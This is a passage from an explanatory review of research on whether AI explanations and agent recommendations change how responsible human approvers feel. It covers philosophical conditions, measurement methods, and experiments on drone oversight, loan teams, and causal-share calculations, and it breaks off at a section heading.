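# Do AI explanations change how responsible human approvers feel?

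## What does it mean for an approver to feel responsible?

Human approval of AI actions means that an AI system proposes a step and a person must consent before it takes effect. Developers build this into many AI agents, which are systems based on language models that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. The person usually sees some information first, such as the system's reasons or a confidence score. Psychologists and computer scientists have started to ask how this information affects approvers, and in particular whether it makes them feel more or less responsible for what follows.

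A clerk in an online shop's customer service department might work with an AI agent that goes through the day's complaints, looks up the orders and proposes to refund 40 customers €80 each. The agent cannot send the money without the clerk's approval. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, and "authorizing large refunds" as an example of a high-risk action that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the run pauses after the model decides that an action is needed, and resumes from the same point once someone has approved or rejected the action. The developer can store the paused run, so approval or rejection can come much later. OpenAI's sample code prints only the name of the pending action, and the developer chooses what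 else the clerk sees.

The clerk is an approver, a person who must consent before the system's recommendation or proposed action takes effect. The recommendation is the option the agent proposes (refund these 40 orders), without the reasons. Suppose the clerk clicks "approve" and eleven of the refunds go to one fraudster with eleven accounts. Following a wrong recommendation is called overreliance. The question of whether the clerk is responsible for the lost €880 has at least five meanings, which studies often fail to distinguish.

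Felt responsibility is how far a clerk who approved a fraudulent payment says they are morally answerable for the loss. Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, their effects. The two overlap, but a clerk can have a vivid sense that their click moved the money and still think the fraud was not their doing. A manager who was on holiday that day may feel thoroughly responsible without feeling that they controlled anything.

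Causal responsibility is how much the clerk's decision contributed to the outcome, regardless of how responsible they feel. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, treat it as the share of the result that comes from the human alone, and compute it from how far the person's choices vary independently of the system's output. If the clerk approves every batch, the shop sends out the same refunds it would have sent without them. The clerk can still be formally accountable, meaning they have to answer to someone for the refunds. Douer and Meyer call this role responsibility, and point out that giving a person a role does not determine what that person causes. For example, the shop can write "responsible for all refunds" into the clerk's contract before the agent has processed any complaints.

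The remaining sense is blame by others, which is how far observers hold the approver, the AI system or its developer at fault. Researchers study it by asking outsiders to judge a harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, for example, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about causality, blame and foreseeability. A clerk may have full formal accountability but almost no causal responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, a study of people overseeing a delivery drone, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) warn that such a person becomes a scapegoat.

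### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if, and only if, they meet two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes these as a control condition (did the person act freely?) and an epistemic, or knowledge, condition (was the person aware of what they were doing?). On one standard reading, control means the person could have done otherwise.

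The encyclopedia illustrates the knowledge condition with an example in which John presses a switch on the wall and starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on the treadmill, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the switch was for a light, he does not seem to be to blame. For blame to be fair, he might have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives open to him.

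An "approve" button is a lot like John's. A clerk who sees only a total on the screen knows that they are paying refunds but not that eleven of them go to one person. A line reading "eleven of these orders share a bank account" would change what the clerk knowingly does. It would also make the moral significance clear, because giving the employer's money to a thief is wrong in a way that refunding a disappointed customer is not. The clerk would learn about consequences from a note that the payments are final, and about alternatives from a note that they can split the batch. So there is a fairly direct case that explanations support responsibility.

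Philosophers disagree about the details. Some hold that the relevant beliefs must be consciously in mind at the moment of acting. If so, a clerk who read a fraud warning in the morning, and approves batches all afternoon without thinking of it, has at least a partial excuse. Others find this far too lenient and also count beliefs the person holds but isn't thinking about. Most philosophers think ignorance does not fully excuse people when it is their own fault, as when John threw away the operating booklet unread. A clerk who never opens a "show reasons" link seems to be in much the same position as John. If so, the shop could make the clerk more blameworthy by adding the link, even though the clerk has learned nothing from it.

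An explanation's effect on control is less obvious, because the clerk can approve or reject a batch with or without one. But rejecting a batch without any grounds is a guess, and few clerks would want to defend a guess to a manager. Grounds can give the clerk a meaningful choice, meaning a choice between at least two options that could each reasonably be taken. Control here depends heavily on knowledge, which may reflect a real connection between the two. The orthodox view treats them as separate conditions, but some philosophers count knowledge as a component of control.

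Faas and colleagues apply the two conditions to people who oversee AI systems, but replace control with a causal condition, which requires that the overseer caused or contributed to the harm. They see a dilemma because extra information can improve an overseer's understanding, while support that removes dangerous options weakens the link between the overseer's choice and the result. A written explanation removes no options, though a persuasive one might make an option very hard to pick.

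The conditions above concern when a person *is* responsible. Only studies can show whether people also feel responsible under those conditions, and the findings depend heavily on how researchers ask.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers most often measure felt responsibility with agreement items, which are statements that participants rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave business students a series of management decisions, each with an AI recommendation. After each decision, the students rated seven statements on a five-point scale, including "I would be personally responsible for the consequences", "I would have control over the final outcome" and "I would feel this decision is MY decision". The researchers combined all seven ratings into a single score for perceived autonomy. The ratings were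 highly consistent with one another (a reliability coefficient of .92 out of a maximum of 1), but a change in the combined score does not show whether felt responsibility changed, or sense of control, or both. The statements were also hypothetical, and the students faced no consequences from their decisions.

Participants in a study by Faas and colleagues watched a simulated drone crash, then rated "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Separate items covered causing the crash, foreseeing it, being in control of it and being to blame for it. This keeps the concepts apart much better, although "responsible" can still mean "I caused it" or "I am answerable for it", and the rating doesn't show which meaning a participant had in mind. Douer and Meyer also report a measure of "subjective responsibility", but most of its items cover other things, such as whether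 participants used the system's indications and whether they relied on them more than on their own abilities. These items measure a belief about one's causal contribution, which is worth knowing, but a person can hold that belief without any moral feeling.

With a slider, the participant sets a marker between "entirely me" and "entirely the AI", or divides 100 points among themselves, the AI system and its developer. The total is fixed, so points given to one party have to come from another. If the clerk learns that the developer skipped its fraud tests and moves 30 points to the developer, the clerk's own share may drop even though they feel as bad as before. Agreement items don't have this constraint. Faas and colleagues used separate items for the overseer, the system and the developer, so a participant could hold all three fully responsible. A fall on a slider is therefore consistent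 with no change on an agreement item.

Sense of agency can also be measured indirectly through temporal binding (psychologists often say "intentional binding"), the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes two ways to measure it. In the older one, participants watch a clock and report when they acted and when the effect came. In the newer one, they press a key, hear a tone after a short delay and estimate the delay. If the real delay is 750 milliseconds and the participant judges it to be 600, the binding score is 600 − 750 = −150 ms. A more negative score means stronger binding, which is usually interpreted as a stronger sense of agency.

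A score like that means little by itself, because people underestimate short delays anyway. Experimenters therefore add passive trials for comparison. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026), for example, an experimenter pressed the participant's finger onto the button. In one block of trials in *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, participants judged a 750 ms delay to be 431 ms on average in active trials and 521 ms in passive ones, giving raw scores of −319 and −229. Only the 90 ms difference between these scores could be an effect of acting oneself.

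Binding is attractive as a measure because participants never hear the word "responsibility", so they can't easily give the answer that makes them look good. But it may not suit the refund clerk, because a refund arrives days after the clerk approves it. Limerick and colleagues note that binding broke down at delays beyond 650 ms in a simple button-pressing task, though it survived at 2,250 ms in a flight simulator. At best, binding would cover the interval between the clerk's click and the confirmation message.

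Researchers also disagree about what the effect reflects. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites a body of research in which binding depends on causation and not on intentional action. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, binding tracked the sense of agency when people acted jointly with another human but not when they acted with a computer, which is a problem for using it to study human–AI work. Salatino, Prével and colleagues found in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) that binding and direct ratings can move in opposite directions. Binding is therefore some evidence about sense of agency, but only remote evidence about felt responsibility.

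### What the approver sees

"Explanation" covers several kinds of information, which probably don't all have the same effect. Here is what the clerk might read for each kind.

| Kind of information | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Bare recommendation | Refund these 40 orders. |
| Rationale, as text | The courier lost these parcels, so the customers are owed the full price. |
| Rationale, as a factor list | Delivery status: lost. Order value: under €100. Earlier claims: none. |
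| Contrast with an alternative | A refund and not a replacement, because the items are out of stock. |
| Confidence score | 92% likely to be correct. |
| Announcement of the next step | After approval, the payments go out at 17:00 and are final. |

A rationale is the set of reasons shown for a recommendation, and a confidence score is the system's stated probability or rating that the recommendation is right. They contribute to different parts of the knowledge condition. The announcement is about consequences, and the contrast is about alternatives. The confidence score doesn't directly provide any of the four kinds of awareness. The clerk can use it to estimate how often such batches go wrong, but not to identify which batch has gone wrong.

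A rationale can also look informative without being informative. Every line of the factor list above could be true of the eleven fraudulent orders, since a new account has no earlier claims. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the trade outlet iStart reports a further worry that rationales written by language models can sound like reasoning without representing the process that produced the recommendation.

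The comparison group matters as much as the kind of information. Margondai and colleagues gave two groups the same AI recommendation, one with a rationale of six to eight bullet points and the other with a brief statement. That design isolates the effect of the reasons. An experiment that compares people who have an AI's help with people who have none cannot separate the effect of any reasons shown from the effect of the AI itself.

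### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that explanations make approvers feel more responsible, because approvers who understand what they are approving and have better grounds to refuse it are less able to feel like bystanders. Margondai and colleagues make a similar prediction about perceived autonomy. Their "enhancement hypothesis" is that reasons let people make an informed choice, which then feels like their own.

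Their competing "paradox hypothesis" is that explanations lower it. A detailed rationale may anchor people to the recommended option, or make the decision look too complex for their own judgement. It may also suggest that the analysis is finished and the human's role is to approve it. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, give a more general reason to expect this. They draw on earlier experiments to argue that people who perceive more agency in an AI system tend to feel less of their own, even when their actual control has not changed, and tend to shift responsibility onto the system. Explanations could plausibly have this effect, but that needs its own test. People expect someone who has deliberated to give reasons, so a fluent rationale could make the AI look like the one who decided.

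The two accounts also differ on how much an explanation's content should matter. If explanations change felt responsibility by giving approvers knowledge, a rationale that lets the clerk spot the shared bank account should raise felt responsibility, and a vacuous one should do little. If they change it by making the AI seem like a decision-maker, a vacuous rationale could lower felt responsibility as much as a good one, provided it is long and confident enough. Both processes could operate in the same person at once. An average effect near zero would then be hard to interpret, because it could mean that approvers ignored the text or that two real effects of similar size cancelled out.

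## Does deciding with an AI make people feel less responsible?

An AI system may change how responsible approvers feel before they read its rationale. If the refund clerk already feels less responsible because an agent picked the 40 orders, a good rationale might restore some of that feeling. If the agent's presence makes the clerk feel more responsible, a rationale that adds to the feeling could make them feel responsible for more than their share. Experiments have found that working with an AI can make people feel either less or more responsible. These findings seem to conflict largely because researchers compared the AI with different things and asked about responsibility at different times, either during the task or after something had gone wrong.

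### When a machine takes over part of a task

Early evidence that people feel less responsible comes from a flight simulator study. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, to supervise a flight and steer it around other traffic. Avoiding another plane took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. In one block of trials, the participant did all three. In the other blocks, the autopilot chose the heading, or chose and set it, or did everything while the participant watched. A message then reported whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated how long it had taken to appear. At the end of each block, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

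With every step that the autopilot took over, participants judged the delay to be longer, which means weaker temporal binding, and felt that they had caused less. Within individuals, estimated delay and rated causation had an average correlation of −0.84, although each person's correlation is based on only four data points.

The block in which the autopilot chose and set the heading is the one that resembles approval, because nothing happened until the participant pressed the button. Participants felt less agency in that block than when they set the heading themselves with the scroll wheel, even though the same keypress put the manoeuvre into effect in both cases. So people can feel rather little sense of having caused an action that depends on their click. The resemblance isn't perfect, because participants had no competing heading to weigh and so no meaningful choice. The sample was also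 tiny, and participants were asked about causing a manoeuvre, not about being responsible for a harm.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found a very different pattern in a joystick task. Sixty people, in two experiments of 30, tried to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly reduced their tracking error by a set percentage, and after each trial they rated how much they had controlled the cursor. They felt *more* in control with 33% assistance than with none (Cohen's d, a standardised difference, was 0.65, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large). Ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% assistance did not differ reliably from ratings without assistance. Ratings fell below the unassisted level only at 95% (d = 0.54) and under full automation.

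Ueda and colleagues summarise this as showing that the sense of agency grows with automation until about 90%. Their comparisons support only the weaker claim that it rises with modest help and then plateaus over a long range. That is still a counterexample to the idea that every increase in automation reduces the sense of agency.

Participants may have taken credit for the help partly because they didn't know about it, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistance raised felt control even among people who knew about it. A more important difference from the flight simulator is that participants kept steering throughout, since the cursor vanished if they left it still for more than a second. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people compare the result they expect from their movements with the result they see, and count it as their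 own if the two are close enough. Someone who approves a finished proposal has made no movements to compare it with. A clerk who rewrites an agent's draft email line by line may be in the joystick users' position, but one who clicks "approve" on a batch of refunds is much closer to the simulator participants.

### Taking advice and handing over the decision

The drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues measures felt responsibility more directly. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without an AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either one.

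This is probably the most relevant result for approvers, because the cadets kept the final decision and the comparison was with deciding alone. Responsibility also fell with both systems. If it had fallen only with the aggressive AI, the cadets might have been excusing attacks they would not otherwise have made. The experiment doesn't show that the AI made binding and responsibility move in opposite directions, because binding rose in morally difficult trials, while responsibility fell with AI support.

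Delegation goes further, because the person gives up the choice altogether. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, ran two experiments on charitable giving with more than 5,600 people. The options were a $5 donation to buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation to buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate, and were randomly assigned either an AI or another participant as the available delegate. In the larger experiment, 27.8% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 18.3% of those offered a person.

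Participants then rated their responsibility on a five-point scale. Among those offered an AI, people who kept the decision averaged 4.13 and people who delegated averaged 3.13. Among those offered a human delegate, the averages were 3.97 and 3.21. The gap is one point with an AI and about three quarters of a point with a person. Hüholt interprets the larger gap with an AI as a sign that AI makes it easier to shift responsibility.

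This interpretation may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI delegate but chose whether to use it. People who cared less about the decision may have delegated more, and Hüholt acknowledges that the causal direction is unclear. The size of the gap is also misleading, because about two thirds of the extra 0.24 points comes from people who *kept* the decision and felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI. People who delegated to an AI scored only 0.08 points below people who delegated to a human. The scores also average three questions (how responsible participants wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how much moral obligation they felt), and about half the participants were answering about a hypothetical donation.

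In the smaller experiment, going by the percentages, 13 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility as a reason, compared with 12 of the 27 who delegated to a person. The most common reason for using the AI was that it would decide better. Hüholt suspects that this belief is partly an excuse, and some experimental evidence supports him. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person rated AI's ability at 2.47 in both cases. Having a real donation at stake and being able to delegate the decision to an AI seems to have made AI look slightly more competent.

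Participants had no information about how the AI decided. Hüholt suggests that detailed information might make delegation even easier to justify. That's a reason to take the paradox hypothesis seriously, though it remains a conjecture. These delegators also differed from approvers in that they never saw a proposal or learned which charity received the money.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* cites studies of drivers to support the claim that AI diminishes people's sense of responsibility. The findings can't establish this because none of them compares automated with ordinary driving. In one study, people who trusted an autonomous driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take back control. But respondents overall said that they accepted responsibility when operating such a vehicle, and their sense of agency had no significant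 influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. These results suggest that someone can accept responsibility on a questionnaire and still fail to watch the road.

Tkiouat's *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation* (2024) reports a survey of 1,665 users of highly automated driving systems. Those with a stronger sense of agency used the system less when their alertness was low. A sense of control may make people more careful about when to delegate, but it's just as possible that careful drivers delegate less and therefore feel more in control.

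### Sharing a mistake with an AI

The strongest evidence against a fall in responsibility comes from judgments made after something has gone wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The first member was human, and the second was either an AI system or another human. An audit then found the team at fault, for example for discriminating between applicants or for lending people more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Some participants imagined being the first member, and others judged someone else in that role. All of them rated that member's responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100.

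| Experiment and mistake | Who is judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: discriminatory lending | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Another person | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
| 2: filing error | Another person | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans beyond clients' means | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
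| 4: discriminatory lending | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Another person | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, participants assigned more of the responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, contrary to the expectation that people will readily blame a machine. They held themselves less responsible than they held others (55.64 against 64.10 in the fourth experiment), but an AI partner raised both scores by about the same amount.

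Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as lacking autonomy. In their view, people are less inclined to blame a system that works within limits set by others, so they blame the human, who could have questioned or overridden it. To test this in the second experiment, they asked participants to divide autonomy between the two team members on another set of sliders. The human scored about 70 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable, attributed 5.33 of the 12.15 points of extra responsibility to perceived autonomy.

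That leaves more than half the effect unexplained, and the evidence that perceived autonomy explains the rest is fairly indirect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it. Participants also rated it after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have rated the human as more autonomous because they had already blamed that person. All the participants in that experiment were judging someone else. The explanation may well apply to people judging themselves, but none of the four experiments tested this. The researchers found that neither a threat to self-worth nor a tendency to see less of a mind in the AI accounted for the effect.

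The scores also may not directly measure how guilty an approver would feel. The situations were imaginary, and accepting blame for a fictional bank's mistake has no consequences. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, so there is no public record of their planned analyses, although the consistency across four samples makes a chance result less likely. A slider score could also rise only because participants saw less point in blaming the partner.

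People disagreed much more about how to share responsibility for a mistake with an AI than with a human colleague. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one. In the third, it was 24 with an AI and 15 with a human. So even where people took more responsibility on average with an AI, a sizeable minority could still have put most of it on the AI.

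Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner and had no group that worked alone. A loan officer deciding alone would presumably take nearly all the responsibility. The results are therefore consistent with an AI partner lowering felt responsibility, as long as a human partner lowers it more.

### When ratings and timing disagree

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) measured sense of agency in two ways. Participants watched a growing circle and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but waiting too long lost them the maximum. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", a smiling avatar controlled by a simple program that could also stop the circle. After each trial, participants reproduced the interval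 between a tone and the circle's change of colour, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

Working with Bobby lowered rated control from 68.66 to 63.45 in the first experiment and from 71.56 to 61.98 in the second. The researchers analysed only trials in which the participant had stopped the circle, so people felt less control over an outcome they had brought about in the same way. The second experiment also included blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Ratings there (69.74) were about the same as for working alone, so the drop came from having a partner who might have stepped in rather than from having company.

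Temporal binding, by contrast, was stronger with Bobby. Participants reproduced 98% of the real interval when alone and 91% with Bobby in the first experiment, and 89% and 84% in the second. The differences were small (d = 0.24 and 0.28), and in a Bayesian analysis the evidence from the first experiment was only anecdotal. When Bobby merely watched in the second experiment, participants reproduced 87% of the interval, which did not differ reliably from either of the other conditions. This casts doubt on Le and colleagues' proposal that binding strengthened only when Bobby could act.

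Their explanation is that participants working alone had to press the key or take the maximum loss. With Bobby there, leaving it to the partner was also a sensible option, so pressing the key was more of a choice. Earlier research links having more options to stronger binding. But when people consciously rate their control, they may take into account everyone who could have acted. If so, having a partner can make people feel that their action was more deliberate and also that the outcome was less their own.

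In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki recruited 46 students in pairs and gave each a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Students worked alone, with the other student or with a computer. When they worked with a partner, the cursor sat midway between the two partners' positions, and the arm pulled the student towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, students' average sense of agency was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with the other student and −2.24 with the computer, but their average estimates of the delay between button press and tone did not differ reliably between the three conditions.

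Agency ratings fell sharply with the computer, but average binding did not change. In human pairs, students who felt that they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who didn't (d = 0.82). Woolford and Suzuki could not run the same test for the computer, because all but two students gave it a negative rating and the ratings hardly varied. The low ratings are unsurprising, since the computer picked a button at random and dragged the student's hand to it. The researchers conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the timing of an event is, and a machine that moves the hand smoothly and forcefully is very predictable.

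This is a fairly serious problem for studies that use a single measure. With only timing data, Berberian and colleagues would still have reported a loss of agency, but Le and colleagues would have reported a gain, and Woolford and Suzuki no average change. If a rationale strengthens binding on an approval screen, approvers might consciously feel more in control, less in control or no different. Direct ratings are a safer guide, but participants in the simulator, joystick, circle and motorised-arm experiments rated control, causation or intention, not how responsible they felt.

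### How far the results fit together

The refund clerk might decide alone, with a colleague or with an AI agent. The cadets' ratings suggest that the clerk would feel less responsible with the agent than alone. The lending experiments suggest that, after a mistake, the clerk would take more of the responsibility with the agent than with the colleague. Both would be true if people feel most responsible when deciding alone, less responsible with an agent and least responsible with a colleague.

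That order is plausible, but it's a guess assembled from separate studies, and the lower two places are less certain. Hüholt cites an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel that found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between human teams and teams of humans and AI. Woolford and Suzuki's students ranked the computer below the human partner, but they were rating agency, and the computer took hold of their arm, which few AI agents do. The ranking may depend on how much freedom the partner leaves the person to act, and software can leave more or less than a colleague does.

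The timing of the question probably explains some of the conflict too. In the simulator and the circle task, people reported how an action felt shortly after performing it. In the lending experiments, they assigned responsibility for a known harm, and the loan decisions were only mentioned briefly in a story. The clerk could feel both ways in the same week. On Monday, clicking to approve feels like a formality because the agent did the work. On Thursday, eleven refunds turn out to be fraudulent, and blaming the agent is unsatisfying. A low rating on Monday would not predict a low one on Thursday, and Monday is when feeling responsible could still lead the clerk to check the batch.

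Approvers also differ in how they are involved. They don't give up the choice, as people who delegate a donation do, or keep working throughout, as joystick users do. The closest matches are the cadets and the simulator participants who pressed only the final button, and both groups reported feeling less responsible. An approver who used to decide alone will probably feel somewhat less responsible once an AI makes the recommendations. But if the AI replaces a human colleague, the approver may feel more responsible for mistakes than before.

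## Does felt responsibility follow the control an approver really has?

Clerks who feel less responsible once an AI agent picks the refunds may be right, because the agent now does most of the deciding. An explanation that makes approvers feel more responsible is of doubtful value if they have no more influence than before. Faas and colleagues tested the link between control and felt responsibility by changing how many options people had and asking how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer calculated how much people contributed to a series of decisions and asked them to judge their own contribution. None of these researchers varied an explanation, so anything their results imply about explanations is an inference.

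### Choosing among options that all fail

In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, 274 people recruited online each oversaw ten simulated delivery flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, a tone signalled an emergency such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared, including flying higher, flying left and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one, and could also refuse them all. A simulated AI blocked any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one.

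On each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never blocked it. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that the researchers left open the wrong actions that people had most often chosen in a previous study. Participants with two options therefore faced a tempting mistake each time, while participants with one option could only go wrong by doing nothing.

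The drone crashed on the tenth flight regardless of what participants chose, so that everyone would have a failure to judge. Participants then reported how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. Having four or six options instead of two made no significant difference. People with one option also had a weaker sense that they had caused the crash, and felt less able to foresee or understand it.

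The paper gives test statistics and box plots but no averages. Dividing each test statistic (a Kruskal–Wallis H) by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in people's ranked answers that the number of options accounts for. That share is 36% for felt responsibility, 21% for perceived causation and 7% for perceived knowledge. The 36% figure is very large for a questionnaire item and may result from a misprint, since the paper reports p = .01 for each comparison between one option and more, and an H that large should produce far smaller p-values.

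The paper is also inconsistent about whether the number of options changed how responsible participants held the AI. The abstract says it did not, but the results section says it did (H = 11.35, p < .01), with a significant difference between one option and six. The text does not give the direction. Ratings of the developer did not differ. By the same calculation as above, the number of options accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the AI's rating. Participants may therefore have felt less responsible themselves without holding the AI or the developer much more responsible.

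Participants with one option saved more drones than the others because the AI had removed every wrong answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. Limiting participants to one option was therefore the only restriction that clearly prevented crashes, and it was also the one that lowered felt responsibility. The benefit would shrink if the AI sometimes blocked the right action.

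The last flight is the most informative part of the experiment because nobody could have saved the drone. Participants with several options still felt more responsible than participants with one. Some of those options looked plausible, so it seemed to them that they had a meaningful choice. Their felt responsibility followed this apparent choice, even though they had no control over the crash.

The gap could also come from participants' earlier results, as much as from the number of options they had. Participants received feedback after every flight. Those with one option had watched the AI's pick succeed up to nine times, and when it failed, the AI was the obvious thing to blame. Those with more options had generally crashed drones through their own mistakes and had good reason to think they had done so again. Testing a group with one option and an AI that had already failed a few times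 would help separate the two explanations.

In the 2024 paper, having only one option reduced perceived autonomy, a related feeling, more as participants practiced. After the first flight, participants with one option rated their autonomy 0.2 to 0.5 points below the other groups on a seven-point scale, and none of these gaps was significant. After the last flight, with only about ten minutes of actual interaction, the gaps were 0.5 to 0.9 points. People who approve an agent's requests for months might lose much more of that feeling, but ten flights are too few to tell.

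### Calculating a person's causal share

To judge whether people feel *too* responsible, or not responsible enough, researchers need a figure for what they really contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, derive one from information theory. Suppose an observer knows what the automated system recommended. Whatever the observer still can't predict about the outcome must come from the person. Douer and Meyer divide this remaining uncertainty by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

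causal share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the outcome, which for an approver is the final decision, and Y is the system's recommendation. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is −Σ p log₂ p over the possible values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has an entropy of zero. H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains for someone who knows Y. The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the outcome and 1 if the two are independent. (The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y). The 2019 paper mistakenly prints H(X) as the term to subtract, while the 2018 paper has it right.)

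For example, an agent might review individual refund claims and recommend paying half of them and refusing half. If a clerk follows 80% of each kind of recommendation, the clerk also pays half the claims (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), so the total uncertainty about the clerk's decision is one bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces that uncertainty to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. The clerk's causal share is therefore about 0.72.

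A clerk who follows 95% of the recommendations has a share of about 0.29, and one who follows 99% has a share of 0.08. These are shares of uncertainty, and a few unpredictable refusals create a lot of uncertainty. The percentage of outcomes that each clerk changed would be 5% and 1%, compared with 20% for a clerk who follows 80% of the recommendations.

Suppose the shop adds a well-written rationale to each recommendation, and the clerk goes from following 80% to following 95%. The clerk's causal share falls by more than half, and by the same amount whether the rationales are sound or merely persuasive, and whether the clerk ends up feeling more responsible or less. In the balanced case, an explanation that only makes people agree more always lowers their causal share, provided they already agree more often than not. If the clerk has read the reasons and now feels that the decisions are their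 own, felt responsibility has risen while causal responsibility has fallen.

A smaller share isn't necessarily bad. If the agent is usually right, most of the clerk's earlier refusals may have been errors, in which case the shop is better off without them.

### Do people know how much they contribute?

In the first of two experiments by Douer and Meyer, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and decided whether each was an "intact" item, from a generally shorter population, or a "defective" one. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Half the students had a hard version of the task, in which a person judging by eye could get about 69% right, and half had an easy version, in which a person could get 87% right. Every student worked with both a poor system, which was right 69% of the time, and a good one,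 which was right 87%.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One system weighted errors the same way the students' payoffs did. The other was biased so strongly toward catching defects that it wrongly flagged 65% of the intact items.

Douer and Meyer compared three values. The theoretical share is what a perfectly rational person would have, the measured share comes from the students' choices, and the subjective value is the students' own judgement of their contribution.

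| Task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Subjective value (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (experiment 2) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (experiment 2) | Good, but over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

In the first experiment, students with the hard task and a good system kept a causal share of 46%, when 12% would have been best. They overestimated their ability to tell the items apart, and did so less well than the system alone. They would have scored better by always following the system's lights. A designer who maximised the human's causal share would have made these decisions worse.

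Across six group averages, the students' subjective values correlated closely with their measured shares (0.94). This suggests that people can tell how much they contribute, but it doesn't show how well any individual judged. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, which few approvers do. And a student could give a low subjective value and still feel fully responsible for the result.

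Students also rated their agreement with a statement closer to the ordinary sense of responsibility: "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." In the first experiment, agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the poor system. It was lower for the good system, at 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard one. However, the statement is about people in general, not the student's own responsibility.

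The students seem to have judged their contribution more by their opinion of the system than by remembering how often they had overruled the lights. In Douer and Meyer's mediation analyses, that opinion accounted for half of the indirect effect in the first experiment and three quarters in the second. The measured share accounted for less. If approvers judge themselves in the same way, a rationale that makes an agent look more competent could lead them to play down their own part, even if they refuse as often as before. That would fit the "paradox hypothesis", but these experiments didn't include rationales.

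### Where the measure breaks down

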